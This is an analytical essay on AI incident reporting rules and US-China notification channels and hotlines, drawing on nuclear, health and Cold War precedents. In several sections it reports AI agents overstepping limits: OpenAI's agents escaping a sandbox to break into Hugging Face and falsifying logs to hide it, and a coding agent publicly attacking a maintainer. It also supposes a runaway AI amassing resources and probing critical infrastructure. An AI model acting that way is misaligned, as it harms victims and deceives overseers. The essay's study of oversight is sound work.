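The definition of an incident is the most original part. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega points out that a response team with no water engineer on call may struggle to judge whether an attack on a water treatment plant meets that definition. With a case written in advance, much of that thinking is already done when an attack happens.

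But the proposal also rewards companies for claiming as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This stops companies from claiming too little but brings back much of the original problem, because the team on duty again has to decide what counts as unacceptable. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, which turned out to be a serious gap a year later.

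### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test case because its dates are unusually well documented, mainly in the technical report OpenAI published afterwards.

- **11 to 13 July:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. The victim stops them two days after detecting the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.
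- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible. It has also reported it to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to check whether the attack affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19 July:** A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own systems. At that point nothing connects it to Hugging Face.
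- **20 July:** OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents may have been involved.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

The reporting deadlines below assume that the attack was discovered on 20 July and qualified under each rule. The last column gives reasons it might not have qualified.

| Rule | Clock starts | Report due | Obstacle |
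|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures, for an ordinary operator | About 11 July, when the victim detected the attack | Within 4 hours | Apply to networks in China |
| Ortega's proposal | 20 July | 21 July | Not law, and covers only released systems |
| RAISE Act | 20 July | 23 July | Not yet in force |
| EU code of practice | 20 July | 25 July | Unclear link to Europe; mostly the work of an unreleased model |
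| SB 53 | 20 July | 4 August | State officials say the attack did not qualify |

SB 53 was the only American law in the table that was in force at the time. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

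In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) reach a similar but more hesitant conclusion. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. KQED says in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. I think KQED reads the exclusion too broadly. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking skill, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

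Writing in July, they were also unsure whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The falsified logs that became known later make deception easier to establish. It is harder to establish whether the attack demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". One can argue that it did because the agents were able to break into a company unaided, or that a break-in with no injuries is little evidence about the risk of an event that kills 50 people. A company would have to settle this argument before deciding whether to report, usually with less information than the report is supposed to produce.

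OpenAI published its findings within a day, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reports. Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well here, but OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and the two companies were comparing evidence.

### Late discovery and foreign victims

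A shorter reporting deadline would not have reduced the nine days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government would have had the logs for over a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

Reporting near misses might have shortened this. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The outside investigators, from the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research, examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. It is therefore unclear whether a nuclear-style duty to report failed safeguards would have produced a warning in May or June, but it would at least have forced someone to decide whether to give one. California's attorney general has since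 announced an investigation.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to monitor their agents less closely, because its deadline starts only when they discover an incident. New York's "reasonable belief" test helps a little, but it still depends on what the company learns. Independent inspection could help more. California passed two laws in September 2026 that set standards for outside AI auditors and create a register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, now wants SB 53 toughened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

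Wider reporting duties take engineers away from containing attacks, and an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may overlook the serious one. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice at the start and a fuller report once the emergency is over. They think many events like the Hugging Face attack could have fairly relaxed reporting deadlines.

A relaxed reporting deadline is reasonable when the purpose is to learn from mistakes at home. It is poorly suited to preventing an international crisis, where the danger depends less on the damage than on who suffered it. A minor break-in at a Chinese ministry may be more urgent for the White House than a costly one in Ohio. Lawmakers could keep the relaxed deadline for most incidents but require a two-line notice within hours whenever a company learns that its agents have entered a foreign network without permission. None of the American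 laws requires this. Even a prompt report to California might never reach the federal government, because the state is allowed to pass it on but doesn't have to.

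## Incident notices from one government to another

Suppose the company behind the Chengdu break-in reports it at once, and the report reaches the White House by noon. Officials in Washington then know that the agents attacked the hospital because somebody entered the wrong addresses, while officials in Beijing have only the logs. Washington uses an incident notice to share what it knows with Beijing.

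### From the first report to the joint review

Before repeating the company's account to a rival, someone in Washington has to check whether the agents belonged to the company, whether they are still running, and whether they have reached other hospitals. Triolo told VOA that both governments would need domestic reporting duties for big AI companies, and probably technical staff dedicated to the channel.

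The official on duty then compares the event with the threshold for sending a notice. "Serious harm" is a poor test because only China can measure the harm, and it has not yet received the notice. A narrower test is whether an American AI agent entered a Chinese network without permission, which the official can answer within minutes.

The first message should go out before the investigation ends. It should give the time of the break-in, the addresses the agents used, what the company has done to stop them, and the name of an engineer the hospital's staff can call. It should also state whether any US agency ordered the operation and list what the US government doesn't know yet.

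Follow-up messages correct the first one. If the company discovers six hours later that its agents also copied patient records, the US government has to pass that on, because Chinese investigators will probably find it anyway and then doubt everything else it has reported. Sending updates at fixed times helps, even when there is nothing new to report. Some weeks later, engineers from both countries compare logs in a joint review and agree on what went wrong.

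The victim can also start the exchange. Chinese officials who find American IP addresses in a hospital's logs could ask Washington about them, and U.S. officials might first learn of the incident that way.

### How a notice changes the odds

A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that states could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. An incident notice could reduce that risk.

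Say that Chinese officials start with a 30% chance that the break-in was deliberate. They expect Washington to send a notice after 80% of accidents and after 20% of attacks, since an attacker might use one as cover. If a notice arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to about 10%:

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 10%

If no notice arrives, it rises to about 63%:

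(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

The effect depends entirely on the gap between 80% and 20%. If attackers also send a notice 80% of the time, the chance stays at 30% with a notice (0.24 / 0.80) or without one (0.06 / 0.20).

A channel therefore makes silence more dangerous. Without one, Beijing would learn nothing from silence and its estimate would stay at 30%. But American officials may be silent only because the company hasn't told them yet. Suppose they learn enough to send a notice on the first day after only 30% of accidents. Silence that day should then raise Beijing's estimate only to 33%, but Chinese officials who still expect a notice after 80% of accidents will raise it to 63%. Each government should tell the other how fast its companies have to report, so that neither reads too much into silence on the first day.

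In a real case, OpenAI was late in telling the Australian government about the breach of a health data portal used for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If Australian officials had first put the chance of a deliberate attack by their American ally at only 2%, silence would have raised their estimate to about 8% on the same assumptions, far too low to justify retaliation. The same delay after a breach of a Chinese portal could have left Chinese officials thinking that an attack was more likely than not.

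A company's notice also leaves out whether its government was behind the incident, which a rival would want to know. OpenAI can explain what its agent did, but only the US government can state that none of its agencies was behind it.

### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Their Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War also requires the side that owns the weapon to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each must also notify the other when warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems, if this could create a risk of war. Urgent messages go mainly over the leaders' hotline.

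The word "unexplained" is useful for AI because it means a government can't delay its message until it knows the cause. The agreement also lets either side ask the other for information about an incident. It doesn't provide for inspections or penalties, and it has no end date.

The public record of such notices is thin and mixed. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. Officers soon recognised the mistake, but Soviet leaders seem to have learned of it from the press, and Leonid Brezhnev complained to Jimmy Carter a few days later. Washington could argue that no notice was due because the alarm never created a risk of war. The weakness of that threshold is that the government that made the mistake gets to judge how dangerous it was.

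The Soviet government was more forthcoming in October 1986, when an explosion and fire crippled the missile submarine K-219 in the Atlantic. Within about a day, Soviet officials told the United States about the accident and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The Chernobyl disaster that April probably influenced their quick response more than the wording of the 1971 agreement did.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

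The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, a monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, over 1,000 kilometres away, detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes. Staff at first suspected a leak in their own plant. Sweden traced the fallout to the Soviet Union and asked for an explanation, and Moscow announced the accident that evening.

By September 1986, states had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. The notice gives the nature, time and location of the accident. Later messages add the likely cause,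 the size of the release, the weather and the protective measures taken. An affected state can ask for more information, and the sender must respond promptly. Every member also names a contact point available around the clock.

The United States, Russia and China all belong to the convention. Washington and Beijing have therefore already accepted a duty to report accidents to each other, even embarrassing ones, at least when radiation could cross a border. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily.

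The IAEA also helped create the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. A rating reflects harm to people and the environment, damage inside the plant, and failures of safeguards even if nothing escaped. The IAEA asks states to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours, but reporting is voluntary.

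A severity scale helps people in different countries understand each other, but waiting for a rating is a bad reason to delay the first message. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to 5, and took a month to raise it to 7.

The convention has not ensured that governments send notices either. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. The evidence pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied an accident there and no government sent a notice. The amounts over Europe were too small to hurt anyone, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to send one.

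### Four questions about a disease outbreak

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, have a threshold that an official can apply without knowing the full facts. Under Annex 2 of the regulations, the official asks four questions:

1. Is the event's impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
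4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of making the assessment. It should complete the assessment within 48 hours, so a notice can take up to three days. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype always requires a notice, whatever the answers.

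The method would transfer fairly well to AI. In the Chengdu case, officials might disagree about whether a day without hospital admissions is serious, but they would answer yes to two other questions, because the break-in is unusual and the agents could easily spread to other networks. Three days would be far too slow, though, because the agents can attack another hundred hospitals in that time.

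The present rules exist in large part because of SARS, which appeared in southern China in November 2002 but wasn't officially reported to the WHO until the following February. States have since missed the deadline for different reasons. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, about three months after the first case, because its clinics hadn't recognised the disease. Better laboratories would have helped. In 2019 the WHO complained publicly that Tanzania was withholding details about suspected Ebola cases, and Tanzania still didn't provide them. That was a political choice, and the regulations have no penalty for it. China's reply about Wuhan in January 2020 was also late.

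### Eight criteria and ten AI incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to write comparable triggers for AI and then tested them on ten cases. They considered 27 possible factors and settled on eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Did AI help cause the event, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
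3. Did an AI system help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the event share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. Does the harm fall into a recognised category, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
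6. Does containing the event require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss expose a fault that other systems or countries share?

The three possible results are "escalate", which means that governments need to coordinate; "alert", which means that they should share information or offer support; and "discard", which means that no international response is needed.

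| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| Researchers get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert | Near miss |
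| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | Of wider concern, but below the threshold for escalation |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's army reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
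| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the event |
| Russian military intelligence funds fake news made with AI | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting harm |
| A network of more than 280 pro-Kremlin websites feeds disinformation into AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting harm |

The test exposed problems with definitions. The Grok images and the harm to ChatGPT users each reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none. The scale has no way to combine ratings across categories, so the decision to escalate both cases seems to have relied on the assessors' judgement. Developers also measure harm differently. OpenAI counts users with "risk factors", while Anthropic counts conversations with "disempowerment potential", so the two figures can't be combined.

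Gomez and colleagues also found that the people who need the data often don't have it. Developers hold nearly all the early signs of danger but have the weakest incentive to report them. No single developer can see a pattern that runs across several companies. Even pooling the companies' records would not have revealed the Russian campaign, which was discovered through intelligence work, journalism and independent audits of the media.

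Some harms, such as distress among ChatGPT users, have no clear start or end, so treating them as international incidents would mean issuing alerts constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which monitor fraud and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For sudden events, they point to EU rules on financial technology, which set measurable thresholds such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or effects in at least two EU countries.

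This is a small test with no independent measure of the right answers. The researchers chose the criteria and the cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The mix of cases is also a problem for rivals. Three of the five escalated incidents were covert campaigns linked to states, and a state is unlikely to send a notice about its own. The other two were widespread harms to users, and none of the five involved a runaway agent in a rival's network.

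The Chengdu break-in might get only an alert under these criteria. The agents attacked the addresses somebody gave them, so the developer didn't clearly lose control, and one day's disruption may not reach level 4. The United States and China would need an extra trigger for unauthorised entry into the other country's systems.

But leaving intent out of the criteria was a good decision. Gomez and colleagues argue that officials can rarely establish intent during the first assessment and don't need it to decide whether to escalate. The health regulations likewise require a notice whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

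### The US-China channel

Bessent proposed a notice system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc reports that it would cover AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and that Bessent presented it as a means of communication rather than a treaty. Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". The next day he called it an "incident line" on CNBC. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, the two sides still had to discuss protocols and agree on the main dangers, which he thought might include uncontrollable agents and non-state groups.

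Trump's own ambitions were modest. Before Xi arrived in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's brief announcement of a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. China's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, is almost identical but uses "AI". The Associated Press described the Chinese statement as light on details in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

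A week later, Bessent was still working on the procedure. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported on 3 October that the US had yet to propose the system. The News' *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* adds that Bessent assumed Beijing would agree. He also thought Chinese officials hadn't realised how powerful their own open-source models were. That may be true, but it is an American official's account of Chinese thinking.

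In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times reports that he also said they should have no illusions about their differences. At the Shenzhen summit nine days later, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Back in Washington, Trump said he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody gave details of what these would be or how they would work.

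Neither government has publicly stated a threshold for incident notices. The American proposal was "national security event," which each side could interpret as broadly or narrowly as it liked. A Chinese official might include an American chatbot that spreads forbidden political material, which few American officials would consider an incident.

The governments haven't named the staff either. The earlier Geneva channel of 2024 ended with the change of US administration, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to its staffing. China's foreign ministry led its side of the talks, and Geopolitechs lists the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency and the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) as supporting agencies. A message about runaway agents could easily take a day to move between them.

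The governments also haven't said what a notice must contain or whether the recipient must reply. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents specifies the contents but doesn't require the recipient to reply. If the recipient doesn't have to reply, Washington might not know whether its message reached anyone who could calm the officials studying the hospital's logs.

### Two proposals from the same institute

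The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, has produced two proposals that could fill these gaps. The proposals share an author, Karson Elmgren, so they aren't independent support for the idea.

Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with a coordinating group and several subgroups, modelled on the two militaries' consultations on safety at sea. Technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian, would take part. They would define types of incident, exchange information routinely, write the procedures for notices, and review incidents afterwards.

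Logogram's provisional recommendations, published in July 2026, describe a voluntary channel for urgent technical facts, which officials would keep working by exchanging regular non-emergency messages. It would cover events in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with, endangering life or property so seriously that an urgent, large-scale response is needed. It would not cover slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.

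Logogram suggests that the US State Department run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests frontier models. The State Department already hosts the American end of the nuclear notice system. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which has more technical knowledge, or let it lead.

The proposals differ most on the military's role. Godek and Elmgren include military cyber specialists and would adapt existing defence channels to cover accidents with military AI in the physical world. Logogram proposes that civilian agencies host the channel because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political disputes. For a break-in at a hospital, the civilian channel seems the better choice. It could also start before definitions are finished in the larger dialogue, and Logogram argues that the governments shouldn't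 wait for perfect domestic reporting systems either.

But the channel would exclude clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state, as well as arguments about attribution. In the Chengdu case, Chinese officials might attribute the break-in to Washington within the first hour and decide that the channel doesn't apply, just when a notice could show they were wrong. A better rule would let either side send a notice about any incident, whatever the recipient suspects, and leave accusations to another forum. A sender must also be free to identify its own company as the source, since that is the most useful information a notice can contain.

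### Secrets, blame and false notices

A government may worry that a notice will reveal secrets. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If the victim has already noticed the attack, the first message reveals fairly little, because the victim's own logs already contain the addresses and times.

Break-ins that the target hasn't detected are harder to report, because a notice would show Beijing what American AI agents can do, and any reply would show Washington which intrusions Chinese defences miss. The two governments would do well to start with incidents that cause visible disruption and leave hidden ones until the channel has a track record.

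Senders also have reason to fear blame. South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. A government that saw this might prefer not to report its own incident. Washington can at least separate itself from OpenAI. Bessent told CNBC that the Hugging Face attack was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Holding the company responsible makes it easier for a government to admit what happened, but it gives the company another reason to hide it.

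An agreement could state that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility. Joint reviews could follow international aviation practice, in which investigators look for causes without assigning blame. Neither rule would stop Beijing from publicising an American mistake when relations are tense. Washington's incentive to send a notice therefore has to be that Chinese officials would otherwise see the logs without any explanation from the United States.

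False notices are the most serious of these problems, because a state could attack a hospital and then report the attack as an accident. Washington can make its notices harder to fake by including details that Chinese engineers can check and by shutting down the AI agents involved within the hour. A quick shutdown should help reassure Beijing about a disruption, because an attacker who wanted to keep a hospital closed would have to continue the attack. A notice should reassure Beijing much less about stolen data, because a spy who has already copied the patient records loses nothing by stopping.

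Lying also makes later notices less convincing. If Beijing catches Washington disguising one attack as an accident, it may assume that half of all attacks come with a false notice, rather than 20%. The next honest notice would reduce its suspicion from 30% only to about 21%, instead of to 10%.

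## Crisis communication between governments

An incident notice works best when it arrives before the receiving government has decided how to respond. Suppose Washington's notice about the Chengdu break-in arrives an hour after a Chinese cyber unit has retaliated by shutting down an American power company's computers. Chinese leaders want to know why they should believe the notice, and American leaders want to know whether China is about to attack a second company. The two governments have only a few hours to ask these questions, deny what is false and perhaps arrange a truce. Crisis communication means this kind of exchange, along with the communication lines, staff and procedures that governments prepare for it.

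### What a working line needs

During a crisis, a call between governments over ordinary networks may fail if AI agents have spread to telephone companies' systems, or if China has cut off foreign internet traffic to contain them. Governments therefore use dedicated circuits, with a spare on a different route. They also need proof of who is speaking, which usually comes from encryption keys the two sides exchanged beforehand.

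Mid-afternoon in Beijing is the middle of the night in Washington, so both ends need staff around the clock. Operators can't promise that the United States will hold back from a counterattack, so they have to be able to reach an official with real authority within minutes. Leaders should decide in advance what that official may say without further approval, such as that no US agency ordered the break-in. A technical expert should be there too, because if the American company says it has "revoked the agents' credentials", a general needs someone to explain whether the agents have actually stopped.

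Agreeing on the form of first messages before a crisis saves time and avoids arguments. The two sides can prepare a form in both languages, with the contents of an incident notice and a space for the sender to ask the other side to hold off from specific actions. Translators can then decide in advance whether the Chinese text should use *shigu* (accident) or the more neutral *shijian* (incident).

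Regular drills show whether crisis communication between governments works. A useful drill would include a call at 3 a.m. when the usual official is on leave.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his messages home through a telegraph company's messenger. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes his recollection that the embassy could only pray the young man wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way.

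In Geneva on 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". The agreement, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), required each government to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The United States wanted to reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

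The U.S.-Soviet hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier was the backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated. Written messages gave leaders time to consult advisers, prevented harm from an interpreter's mistake or an angry tone of voice, and left a record. Later agreements added satellite circuits and then fax machines. The U.S. Department of State (1984) valued the fax machines for their speed and their ability to send maps and charts.

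The link had its first real test on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to Lyndon Johnson that morning, and they exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake. Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and told Kosygin why. Without this message, Soviet officers who saw the planes on radar could have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

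Two days later Kosygin threatened "necessary actions, including military" if Israel didn't halt its advance into Syria. Llewellyn Thompson, an American diplomat who had served as ambassador in Moscow, checked the Russian original to confirm that it contained the word "military". Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop, and meanwhile moved American warships closer to Syria. A ceasefire took hold that day.

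The message about the aircraft is probably the best evidence that the hotline was useful, because it cleared up a specific misunderstanding before it could do harm. The hotline's role in the ceasefire is much less clear, because the warships were also a signal and Israel had already achieved most of its aims.

### The risk reduction centres and the cyber line

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which later handled the missile launch notices. Some US senators had wanted the centres to help manage crises too, but the Reagan administration confined them to notices and left crises to the leaders and their diplomats. The steady traffic is useful preparation for emergencies because the staff use their equipment every day.

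In June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed that the centres would also carry notices about serious cyber incidents, and they set up a direct voice line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

The Obama administration used the centres' channel on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election. According to later American press reports, it told Moscow that the United States had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia against election systems and would regard meddling as unacceptable. Moscow confirmed receipt the next day but did not reply until after the election, when it sent a denial.

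The channel worked technically, so Russian officials couldn't claim they had missed the warning, but it gave them no reason to answer honestly or in time. American officials saw no major attack on the voting itself, but nobody outside the Russian government can tell whether the warning helped prevent one.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China set up a hotline for their leaders in 1998 and one for their militaries, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Both have a poor record. According to War on the Rocks, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

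On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy reconnaissance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Logogram says that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered, while War on the Rocks says that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond. Either way, the governments were not talking in the first hours, when each was deciding whom to blame. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days while diplomats argued over an apology. They settled on a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for entering Chinese airspace without permission.

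The Defense Telephone Link wouldn't have been much faster. According to Logogram, the two sides need 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Ruhl describes one case in which the link reportedly helped. In 2020, Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack before the US election, and Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, allegedly promised his counterpart that he would call before any attack. The scare had built up slowly enough for the two militaries to arrange a call.

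The link went unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that Beijing suspended the link. Logogram says, more precisely, that China never formally suspended it but cancelled several related military talks, which left the link unusable in practice.

In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Beijing did not answer American diplomats' first questions, then released information slowly, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. After an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, and his ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

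Scheduled meetings have gone better, at least when relations are calm. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, also from 1998, officers from both sides discuss recent encounters between their ships and aircraft and review how well the agreed rules for them are working. Beijing cancelled these talks after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed in 2024. In 2026 the officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Such meetings can't settle a crisis already under way, but the officers learn who their counterparts are. China also uses the meetings to press its complaints. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement after the Hawaii meeting repeated China's opposition to "close-in reconnaissance".

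### Why Beijing doesn't pick up

One explanation is the way China makes decisions. An Associated Press report in The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, describes a political system that relies on slow consultation among leaders and leaves no room for rival generals to talk in real time. This explains the delay in 2001 fairly well, but it is less convincing for 2023, when the defence ministry promptly refused.

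Leaving a call unanswered can also be a tactic. RSIS points to a 2020 Chinese military text on strategy that suggests China should use unavoidable crises for political ends. An official who answers early may seem to give up the initiative, especially if Beijing thinks Washington caused the crisis.

Chinese officials also object that hotlines make risky behaviour safer for the other side. American and Chinese commentators often compare them to seat belts for speeding drivers. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), Chinese leaders see a hotline as a way for Americans to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. Michael Green, who advised George W. Bush on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that China's military has never been interested in these channels, and that the Chinese are wary of steps that might normalise behaviour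 they consider provocative.

The objection is logical, but the effect would have to be large. If a working hotline halved the chance that a collision between aircraft turned into a wider crisis, the United States would have to fly twice as many risky missions near China to cancel the benefit. There is also little sign that American pilots hold back when communication is down. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The defence link was of little use for much of that time, and the American planes evidently kept flying.

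Chinese leaders may care less about reducing the total risk than about ending the flights. Beijing sees talking about how to conduct them safely as accepting them. Some American scholars sympathize with this view. Semafor's *Beijing and DC's military honchos aren't talking, and that's worrying* cites Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, who thinks both countries share the blame but calls the United States arguably the more dangerous driver of potential conflict.

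The seat belt objection should be weaker for AI accidents. American planes patrol near China's coast far more than Chinese planes patrol near California's, so a military hotline mostly protects American operations. Runaway AI agents, however, could come from either country. If a Chinese company's agents broke into the computer systems of a hospital in Ohio, the company would need to be able to reach the US government.

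### The 2024 proposal for an AI hotline

Ruhl, who managed a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, proposed an AI hotline in June 2024, just after the Geneva talks. It would cover civilian and military systems. The two governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines. He also wanted an agreement modelled on the 1971 one about nuclear accidents, possibly with clauses on announcing major AI training runs and new military AI systems.

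He gives two examples of when it would help. In the first, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and US commanders want to tell the Chinese military that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the second, China learns that an AI system from a laboratory in a third country is amassing resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might then have only minutes to respond together.

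Beijing might ignore this line as well. Ruhl acknowledges this risk but sees it as a reason to put more effort into hotlines, so that the two countries develop the habit of using them. Pacific Forum's *Another "hotline" with China isn't the answer*, written in 2022, argues that a new line would give false hope of resolving disputes faster during a crisis. Both could be right. The habit is much more likely to start with small technical incidents than with a call about Taiwan, and American planners shouldn't count on the line until Beijing has answered it a few times under pressure.

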